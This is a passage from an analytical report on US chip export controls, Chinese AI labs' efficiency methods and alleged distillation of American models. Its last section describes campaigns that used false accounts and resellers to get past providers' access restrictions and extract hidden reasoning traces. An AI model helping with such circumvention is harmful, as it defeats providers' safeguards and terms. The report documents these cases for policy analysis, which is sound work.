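On the same day, Nvidia's board announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO following reports of two extramarital affairs* (2026). The New York Times had reported that he had relationships with the former Megaspeed executive, whom American intelligence agencies suspect of passing information to Beijing, and with an Nvidia executive who reported to him. Beijing denies the spying claim, and the Associated Press could not independently confirm the reports. Huang apologised to employees for being unfaithful to his wife but named nobody, according to The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*. Nvidia said before the resignation that it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or its secrets, and it was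 still investigating.

None of this establishes that a personal relationship affected where any chips went. The political effects are clearer. The scandal put Commerce under pressure to issue a rule on remote access, which lawyers had long expected, and Congress is now considering several more bills on chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips. If it works, smuggling will become harder at the same time as renting, and it will be difficult to tell which change hurt Chinese laboratories more.

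### The first reported effects

The most specific evidence of delay comes entirely from unnamed sources in a Reuters story of 26 November, which The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Tencent's and Alibaba's warnings are on the record.

| Company | Reported effect | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5, due in November, is late and could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or beyond | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
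| Moonshot | The six months between major releases could become twelve or more, if it loses all overseas computing power | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| Tencent | Slower training of its Hunyuan models and later updates | Martin Lau, Tencent's president, on a call with analysts |
| Alibaba | A shortage of computing power that could worsen over the next two years | Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive |

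GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule when the rule took effect, so the rule can't have caused the original delay. One of the sources attributed part of that delay to American laboratories' defences against distillation. Z.ai had then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, and the rule puts that date at risk. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times the 750 billion in the base model of GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November. If the same share of parameters is active for each token and the training data stay the same, GLM-5.5 needs four times as much pretraining compute.

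Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, made the same distinction to VOA. He expects defences against distillation to slow post-training fairly soon, and with it the smaller updates between flagship models. Limits on rented computing power would mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind the flagships. Z.ai can therefore keep improving its older model while the bigger one is on hold. The company claims, based on its own assessment, that GLM-5.4's new design matches models with two to three trillion parameters.

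The worst case in Moonshot's conditional forecast may not happen, but longer intervals between releases would increase its average lag even if each new model were as close to the American frontier at release as before. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the day it came out. If Moonshot released nothing else for six months, its lag would grow to over ten months before the next model arrived. After twelve months it would be over sixteen, and the average lag across the interval would be three months longer than with a six-month interval. In practice, Moonshot releases smaller updates, such as K3.1 Pro, between major models, and other Chinese laboratories release models in the meantime.

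Tencent's and Alibaba's statements carry more weight because named executives made them to investors. Executives may blame slow growth on a chip shortage, but they also have reasons to play down delays when they are trying to sell AI services. Both companies, along with ByteDance, reportedly hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they will get the best Chinese ones first. According to Hindustan Times, the new rule means that Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from T-Head, its own chip unit. The smaller laboratories have fewer resources, are unprofitable, and need new models to raise money, so a long delay could threaten their survival.

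Rental prices give some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's statement. The Business Times reported that the cost of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, and that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. Prices would fall if Chinese tenants were leaving, but new supply could also have lowered them, so the search for new clients is the better evidence.

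### Two readings of the same record

One reading is that the controls worked, but with a delay. On this reading, Chinese laboratories kept up by using stockpiled, rented and smuggled chips, and they moved to another source each time Washington closed one. The order of events supports this. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia sold China chips with slower links, which the rule still allowed. Rentals and smuggling grew after the 2023 rule, and Huawei relied on its stock of Samsung memory after the 2024 rule. Chinese executives started warning of shortages as soon as Washington restricted rentals, which is hard to explain if chips don't matter much.

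The weakness of this reading is that its supporters can explain away almost any result as a delay. If Chinese models are still six months behind at the end of 2027, supporters could say that some other route to computing power remains open. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy in China, already suggests that middlemen might lease it in Japan or Kazakhstan. The argument makes a testable prediction only if it gives a date by which the delay should end.

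The other reading is that the controls led China to economise and to build its own chips. Huang argued this in May 2025, when he called the controls "a failure" and said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent. Huawei's share of the market for AI processors doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025.

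Huang had an obvious interest in opposing the controls, since Nvidia had lobbied against them and he expected the Chinese market to be worth $50 billion in 2026. His evidence also fits the opposite conclusion. He said that Chinese companies would use the "second best" option if they couldn't buy from Nvidia, and making them use worse chips was the purpose of the controls. A larger market share doesn't mean more computing power either, and the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will still have less than 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. The argument about economising is stronger, because Chinese laboratories have trained good models with few chips. But they have published many of their methods, and American laboratories with more chips can use those methods too.

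The readings lead to different expectations for 2027:

| What to watch in 2027 | If controls work with a delay | If controls taught China to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Time between Chinese flagships | Lengthens, most of all at Moonshot and other small laboratories | Returns to about six months after a short disruption |
| Lag behind the American frontier | Grows by two to six months | Stays at about six or seven months |
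| Flagships trained entirely on Chinese chips | None close to the frontier | At least one about as close as today's best Chinese models |
| H200 imports | Beijing lets them in | Beijing keeps them out |

The range of two to six months comes from the earlier formula. If China lost all its rented chips, about a third of what it could use to train its best models, the American compute advantage would become 1.5 times as large. That would add ln 1.5 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.15 years, or about two months, to the American lead. If American compute then grew fivefold in a year while Chinese compute only doubled, the advantage would become another 2.5 times as large, adding about four months. Licences, stockpiles and workarounds would reduce both effects.

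Both readings could be right at different times. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, while the move to domestic hardware makes Chinese laboratories less vulnerable to American restrictions later. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, the controls will have given the United States some time, and how much will depend on how quickly China can mass-produce the chips.

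A wider gap in 2027 won't by itself show that chips caused it, because American laboratories tightened their defences against distillation at the same time. Comparing Chinese laboratories would help separate the two causes. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If the new rule is the cause, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind DeepSeek and Z.ai, although Alibaba's stockpile could hide the effect for a while. If all of them slow down equally, chips are a less likely explanation.

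## What Chinese developers' reports show about getting more from less computing

Chinese laboratories publish much more about how they build their models than American ones do, so their technical reports are the best evidence on whether a shortage of chips has led them to use computing more efficiently. The savings they describe are real, but outsiders have checked only some of them. The best-checked claim, the compute behind DeepSeek-V3, roughly matches what standard formulas predict for a model of its design. American laboratories can use most of the same methods and have more chips.

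### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which it built on V3, a month later. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

A mixture-of-experts model splits the largest part of a layer into many small networks, the experts. V3 has 256 to choose from, and *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper by outsiders who worked with the released weights, explains that a router sends each token to only eight of them. The others do nothing for that token. Only active parameters count in the 6 × N × D rule, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly

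6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the model had used all 671 billion parameters on every token, the total computing would have been 18 times as large, close to Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters every time would also be better. The design saves no memory, since the chips must still hold all the parameters.

Compressed attention deals with part of the memory problem. A model uses the earlier tokens to write each new one, and to avoid repeating work it stores two lists of numbers (a key and a value) for each token in every layer. This cache grows with the text and fills the chip's fast memory. V3 replaces the two lists with one short list and expands it into a key and a value when needed, which takes some extra arithmetic.

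Low-precision arithmetic uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. But 8 bits can represent few distinct values, so one very large number can force the rest of its group to round to nearly zero. To limit this, DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit version's.

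The 2022 export controls clearly affected V3's design. DeepSeek trained the model on H800 chips, which exchanged data slowly, and found that communication between chips would take about as long as computation. Its engineers wrote software that does both at once and limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

For R1, DeepSeek added a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which a program marked several answers to each problem. If two of eight answers are right, the average mark is 0.25. Training then makes the right answers more probable, because they are 0.75 above the average, and the wrong ones less probable. This comparison saves memory because DeepSeek does not need a second model to predict how well the first should do. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, puts R1's reasoning on a par with OpenAI's o1, though R1 scores three points lower on Epoch's index.

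### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The run used 2,048 chips, so it took about 57 days. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours with general formulas for training compute. It predicted 2.5 million, within about 10 percent of DeepSeek's total, and concluded that V3's design follows the usual scaling laws. Its dollar estimate was only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumed cheaper computing. The check uses DeepSeek's parameter counts and estimates the amount of training data with a rule of thumb,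 20 tokens per parameter. It shows that the reported hours are plausible for a model of this size, but it can't confirm how many DeepSeek used.

So the figure is probably accurate for what it covers, which is one successful run. It leaves out:

- earlier research and experiments on the design, methods and data, as DeepSeek itself points out;
- the training of the R1-series model that V3 learned from in post-training, and the reinforcement learning that later produced R1;
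- salaries and the cost of collecting data;
- most of the price of the chips, which at an assumed $30,000 each would be about $61 million for the cluster.

The most important omission from the widely quoted cost of DeepSeek's V3 is spending on experiments. At OpenAI in 2024, the final training runs of released models accounted for less than half of spending on research and training compute. If DeepSeek divided its spending similarly, V3's full cost was several times the quoted figure.

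*LLMs4All* compares V3's $5.6 million with estimates of $50 to $100 million for GPT-4. But V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. Epoch researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, it would have fallen about sixfold over those 21 months, and training GPT-4 would have cost roughly $8 to $16 million even without cheaper chips. V3 was still cheaper, and a better model, but most of the difference in cost was ordinary progress.

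### Larger models, of which less works at a time

Since V3, Chinese models have grown much faster in total size than in the number of parameters that work on each token.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | February 2026 | 230 billion | 9.8 billion | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 22 |
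| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 34 |
| MiniMax M4 | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 42 |

The M2.5 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. M4 has four times as many parameters as V3 but needs less than twice as much arithmetic per token. The extra parameters let a model store more knowledge and specialised skills, but they take up more memory.

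DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so by the same rule pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3. The smaller V4 Flash is better evidence of efficiency. It took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third less than Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2, yet its pretrained version beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests. A later version, V4.1 Flash, came within 3 percent of Anthropic's best on LiveBench.

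V4 also compresses attention further. Some layers merge the stored entries of neighbouring tokens and read only the most relevant ones, while others compress much more heavily and read all the merged entries. DeepSeek calculates that, with a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much cache. The savings are much smaller on short texts. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning, whereas CAISI estimated eight months from tests that covered more fields.

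Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes a different approach. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports, from the released configuration, that the model has 93 layers. In 69 of them it keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation per token does not grow with the length of the text. The other 24 use a version of the compressed attention that DeepSeek published.

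K3 is weak evidence for getting more from less computing, because it is so large. Michael Truell, head of the coding company Cursor, has said that the Opus and GPT models are similar in size to Cursor's 1.5-trillion-parameter model, which scaling01 takes to mean Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. If that is right, K3 has nearly twice as many parameters as an American model it beat on most of Moonshot's chosen benchmarks. It also generates more text than the American models to reach an answer. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) concludes that, unlike R1, it was not a discount product.

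Outsiders can check less about the other two flagships. Qwen4-Max is closed, so Alibaba is the only source for its parameter counts. Similarly, Z.ai is the only source for the claim that GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size.

### MiniMax M4 on Huawei's chips

MiniMax says high-bandwidth memory was its biggest constraint in developing M4, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). Its engineers cut the cache per token to a quarter of what the previous version, M3, used and moved most of it to solid-state drives, which are slower but plentiful. MiniMax had already claimed that M3 needed a twentieth of its own predecessor's compute per token on very long texts, according to The Decoder's *MiniMax M3 open-weight model with a million-token context challenges proprietary leaders*.

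Global Times reports that M4 produced 1,589 tokens a second per chip on Huawei's Ascend 950DT while serving each user at 100 tokens a second, enough for about 16 users at once. MiniMax claims this is three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, one of the best chips on the market. The Huawei chip has half the GB300's high-bandwidth memory and 13 percent of its peak arithmetic speed.

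The two chips were running different models, so the comparison does not show that the Huawei chip is faster. MiniMax measured M4 itself and took the Kimi figures from SemiAnalysis, and Bloomberg has not verified MiniMax's claims about M4's performance. Software also matters a great deal. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, measured V4 on Huawei, Nvidia and AMD chips and reported a 100-fold performance improvement in 26 days. Once MiniMax publishes M4's weights, outsiders could run the same model on both chips to separate the model's contribution from the chip's.

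A rough calculation explains why a chip with so little arithmetic can do well. Each token takes about 2 × 66 billion = 132 billion operations, so 1,589 tokens a second take

1,589 × 132 × 10⁹ ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second

The Ascend 950DT can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision. Writing M4's answers therefore uses around a fifth of its arithmetic capacity, not counting the work of reading prompts. The chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The GB300 has nearly eight times its arithmetic speed but only twice its memory bandwidth. M4's design reduces the waiting, so it suits a chip with weak arithmetic.

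Pretraining has no such slack, because it processes text in huge batches and can keep the arithmetic units busy. At half an H100's speed and 40 percent efficiency, 10,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about eight weeks for V4 Pro's pretraining and more than a year for a run the size of GPT-5's. Huawei will make enough chips this year for much larger clusters, but the chips have to work together without long interruptions. If each chip failed once every three years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure every two and a half hours, and each failure might force the whole run to restart from its last saved state. During inference, by contrast, the operator moves a failed chip's users to another chip.

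Slower chips make this worse because a run needs more of them, and each extra chip adds links and another possible fault. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* described a 2025 Huawei system that used 384 chips to outperform Nvidia's 72-chip system, at 3.9 times the power.

There is some evidence that Chinese developers have trained models on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Global Times* reports that Z.ai and DeepSeek have trained specific models on Huawei hardware, but does not give the models' sizes. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the V4 models on a cluster of Ascend chips, adjusting all of their parameters. That is harder than inference, but it starts from a model that is already pretrained.

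Training increasingly involves inference, which helps China. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is inference, because the model has to write out its attempts. DeepSeek reported that new software made V4 up to 1.96 times as fast at tasks of this kind, and it tested the method on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. MiniMax plans to raise reinforcement learning to 50 percent of its compute, according to 72news.ru's *Китайская MiniMax выпустила ИИ-модель M4 на 2,74 трлн параметров* (2026). Such a laboratory could move much of its training to Huawei chips and keep its Nvidia chips for pretraining. However, MiniMax admits that its M4 model is well behind the best models outside China.

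### Why following costs less than leading

A leader has to find out which ideas work. If one idea in ten succeeds and each test takes 100 chip-days, the leader uses an average of 1,000 chip-days per improvement, while a follower who knows which idea succeeded may need 100 or 200 to reproduce it. The follower benefits even if the leader publishes nothing about its method. OpenAI's first reasoning models showed in September 2024 that long reasoning could raise scores sharply, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

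Chinese laboratories also save each other experiments by publishing their methods, so they can share the computing used on ideas that fail. DeepSeek trains V4 with Muon, a procedure for adjusting parameters that the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024 and Moonshot adapted to large models in 2025. Moonshot uses DeepSeek's compressed attention.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the most detailed estimate of how quickly the training compute needed to match earlier models falls. It was written by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, the researcher listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before, and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold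 a year at the median score and almost 60-fold on a weighted average. The researcher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

DeepSeek V4 Pro gives a similar rate. CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older, and its pretraining used about a seventh of the computing Epoch estimates for GPT-5. A sevenfold fall in eight months is equivalent to about an 18-fold fall in a year. But the GPT-5 estimate is speculative, and the V4 figure leaves out post-training.

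Comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out many of the method's serious weaknesses. Depending on the score, the estimated yearly fall in training compute ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. The largest value comes from a trend line that starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used very high training compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less, which can't be the result of a week's research. Without Grok 3 and one other high-compute model, the average drops to 44-fold, but the median stays at 16-fold.

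Later models are also more likely to have trained for the tests in the index. Reasoning models shift some of the computing from training to use. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the company's Qwen2.5-72B with a tenth of the training compute, but cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. The estimate also counts gains from training on a stronger model's outputs as progress.

Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three, from Epoch, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a 2025 paper on prices, all of about three- or fourfold a year. They mostly measure how much better the newest methods are, while the MIRI researcher measured how much less computing it takes to match an old capability. When Epoch researchers tried nearly the same method as the MIRI researcher, they got a median of tenfold and considered it unreliable.

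The researcher also predicted that by 29 September 2026, some model would score 65 on the index with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of the compute behind DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Artificial Analysis has since changed its scale, so nobody can check the prediction without rerunning the old tests. V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the old scale in 2025, while the much stronger Claude Opus 5 scored only 63 on the new one in August 2026.

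The estimate is still useful because it may explain why Chinese laboratories are closer than their compute suggests. With a 16-fold gap in training compute and threefold yearly progress in methods, the lag formula gives 12 months. If methods instead improve at the estimated catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, the lag falls to about seven and a half months, close to the one observed. This is weak evidence, though, because the researcher's interval for the catch-up rate, 2 to 200, gives lags from 5 to 14 months.

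### What American laboratories gain from the same methods

If DeepSeek publishes a way to halve the compute needed for a given result and laboratories in both countries adopt it, a laboratory with 16 times as much compute as another still has 16 times as much. Publication narrows the gap only if American laboratories already had the method, are slow to adopt it or gain less from it.

American developers adopt these methods. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from a small American developer, cites Muon and two of Moonshot's papers. Techzine's *Nvidia runs MoE models ten times faster* reports that OpenAI and others built mixture-of-experts models after DeepSeek showed in early 2025 how well an efficient one could compete. But Google researchers had already used the basic idea in a large translation model in 2020, so OpenAI didn't need DeepSeek for it.

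American companies can gain more than Chinese ones from the same efficiency methods because they have newer hardware. Nvidia says that its GB200 system runs mixture-of-experts models, including Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's, up to ten times faster than its previous generation. Chinese companies cannot legally import that system. The main exception is memory savings, which matter most to a laboratory whose chips have little memory, though an American company with many users would want them too.

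The efficiency of the closed American models is mostly unknown, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish comparable details. They may have better methods than the Chinese laboratories have described. Epoch's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises another possibility, that much of what looks like better algorithms may come from better training data. A rival can copy a published attention design in a few weeks, but it still has to find or produce good data for itself, because technical reports usually describe data only in general terms.

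## Evidence that Chinese models learned from American ones

Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. Alibaba researchers described doing so in a 2025 paper, and in September 2026 Anthropic attributed about 190 million exchanges with Claude to five Chinese companies. How much this helped is less clear. The Institute for Progress credited distillation with closing about half of the gap that its compute ratio predicts, but no one has tested that figure experimentally. Much of the activity that American companies detected also came too late to have contributed to the Chinese models that narrowed the gap.

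### How one model learns from another

*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) traces distillation to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Helen Toner heads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

In the classic form, the student model learns to match the teacher model's probabilities. Suppose a sentence begins "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02. Training adjusts the student to reduce

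loss = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for word x and q(x) is the student's. If the student starts with 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the loss is 0.60. It reaches its minimum, 0.38, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student then knows the right answer and also knows that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne. A company can do this with its own models, but not with a competitor's closed model, because the service sends back text without the full list of probabilities.

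Training on the teacher's written answers requires only the text. If the answer is "Canberra", training makes that word more probable in the student's output. If the teacher samples its words from its own probabilities, the average loss over many answers is the same as in the formula. Written answers can therefore teach the student the same thing as the probabilities, but it needs more of them. The developer can also choose questions in fields where its own model is weak.

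The most useful text is often the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which American companies mostly hide. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test of how much this reasoning adds. Each run started from the same pretrained student model. One group of students learned from what users normally see, which is final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's use of tools. The other group also got the teacher's exact reasoning. The training tasks were coding and defensive security, and OpenAI measured how much hacking ability the students gained. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that the students with the exact reasoning did better after fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning, but gives no figure for the advantage. OpenAI ran this study itself, and the result supports its decision to hide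 the reasoning.

A teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a strong model to judge whether another model has correctly translated a large body of code. A pass or fail mark carries at most one bit of information, far less than a written answer, but a grader can reward a good solution it would not have written itself, so the student isn't limited to copying. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that developers use strong models to remove errors and duplicates from training data.

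None of these methods copies the teacher's parameters. Toner says distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but can't "steal" a whole model. The student still needs its own pretraining, and if it only imitates the teacher, it can't learn to do anything the teacher can't.

There is little published evidence on the size of the benefit. According to CNAS, Epoch AI made limited measurements of publicly available distilled models and found meaningful gains on specific benchmarks. Anthropic says its research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it has not published the data.

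### What the American companies allege

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and published much larger figures on 10 September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Developer | Exchanges, February statement | Exchanges, September statement | Period of the September count | Main use, according to Anthropic |
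|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | over 151 million | May to July | Collecting Claude's reasoning to fine-tune Qwen models |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July | Answering Kimi customers with Claude and collecting its reasoning |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Same as Moonshot |
| Z.ai | | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Mostly cleaning training data, also grading |
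| Xiaomi | | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Rerunning its own users' sessions through Claude |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | | Reselling access to American models through a shell company, probably to collect the exchanges |

The September figures add up to 190 million exchanges, but they cover different periods, so the totals are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's 860,000 exchanges a day were about half of Alibaba's daily average over three months. Anthropic also accused a seventh company, SenseTime, of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

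Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and says the developers reached it through resellers and large networks of false accounts. It attributed the February campaigns to them based on network addresses, details attached to the requests, and information from other companies that saw the same users. Some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't inspect these records, but the accusations are specific enough that Anthropic would be embarrassed if they turned out to be false. Making them also meant admitting that millions of these requests got past its defences.

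Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' questions to Claude without the customers' knowledge. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 questions in ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. If this is true, some people who were impressed by Kimi were judging Claude's answers. The practice could also distort any benchmark that tests a model through its developer's own service, although Anthropic doesn't claim that this happened. It could not have affected CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4, because CAISI ran the model on its own servers.

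OpenAI has said that people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI were at the core of an effort to extract hidden reasoning. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, dates the start of the effort to early July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users in spikes on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI did not say how many of those users were associated with Moonshot, and it said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". Independent researchers had shown in early July that hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models could be recovered, which confirms that such extraction was possible but does not identify who did it.

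Others have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts without naming anyone. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six named Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024. The agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own records, so their alert may not be independent confirmation.

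### What Chinese documents show

The best evidence that doesn't depend on an American company is a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It covers more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and describes how training Chinese models with American ones has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use.

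In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba's researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the material and trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems.

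These papers show that the practice is common, since the researchers wrote about it openly. They are weaker evidence about the American lead, because two of the three projects trained small models, none of the papers describes training a flagship model, and GPT-4o was almost two years old when the Meituan paper came out.

The government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI cheaply through Chinese industry. Eight agencies included it in a January policy package on manufacturing. But the documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

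### The replies

Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture and denied that the gains came from distillation, VOA reports. The architecture, which outsiders can see in the released files, is at least partly new. But the files don't reveal the training data, so outsiders can't use them to determine whether distillation contributed. A better design and training on Claude's outputs could both have helped. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

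China's commerce ministry said that the American government's accusation of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

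Distillation is standard practice. OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers, and Google makes its smaller Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls distillation authorised when it happens inside a company or under a permissive licence. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, so doing it anyway breaks a contract. Toner thinks that recreating a competitor's training data this way could also count as acquiring trade secrets improperly. Anthropic says the account networks used stolen credit cards and login details, which would be more serious than distillation and harder to defend as ordinary practice.

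The accusers also sell competing products, and Anthropic has used the accusation to argue for export controls, which it already supported. In February it wrote that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on American models and so does not show that the controls have failed. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic urged tighter controls again in July. These interests are a stronger reason to doubt Anthropic's estimate of how much distillation matters than to doubt its count of exchanges.

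### How much of the catch-up it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner told the Senate in April that it was "unlikely" to be the primary factor. Anthropic has since published larger figures, but they don't measure how much Chinese models benefited either.

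A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that analysts don't have the model or the data, and that the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results are inconclusive. Chinese models are closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles, which may be because those skills are easier to distil or because Chinese laboratories concentrated on the skills that earn money.

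CNAS nevertheless infers a large effect, partly from the volume of text. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported in Anthropic's February statement contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning, and argues that each of the three companies got far more than that. But DeepSeek accounted for under 1 percent of the exchanges, which by Lambert's method is 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data.

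The dates are a problem for the claim that distillation is the main reason:

- DeepSeek released V4 in April, so the 12 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in July can't have helped it.
- Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max on 19 May. At Alibaba's peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, at most 57 million of its 151 million could have come between 1 May and that date.
- Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, eight days before the spikes that OpenAI detected.

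The case for a large effect is strongest for Moonshot, because many of its 23 million exchanges with Claude may have come before K3's release. Earlier campaigns may also have escaped detection, and Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's outputs for three generations of Qwen. Later exchanges could still have helped models released in the autumn, such as Qwen4-Max.

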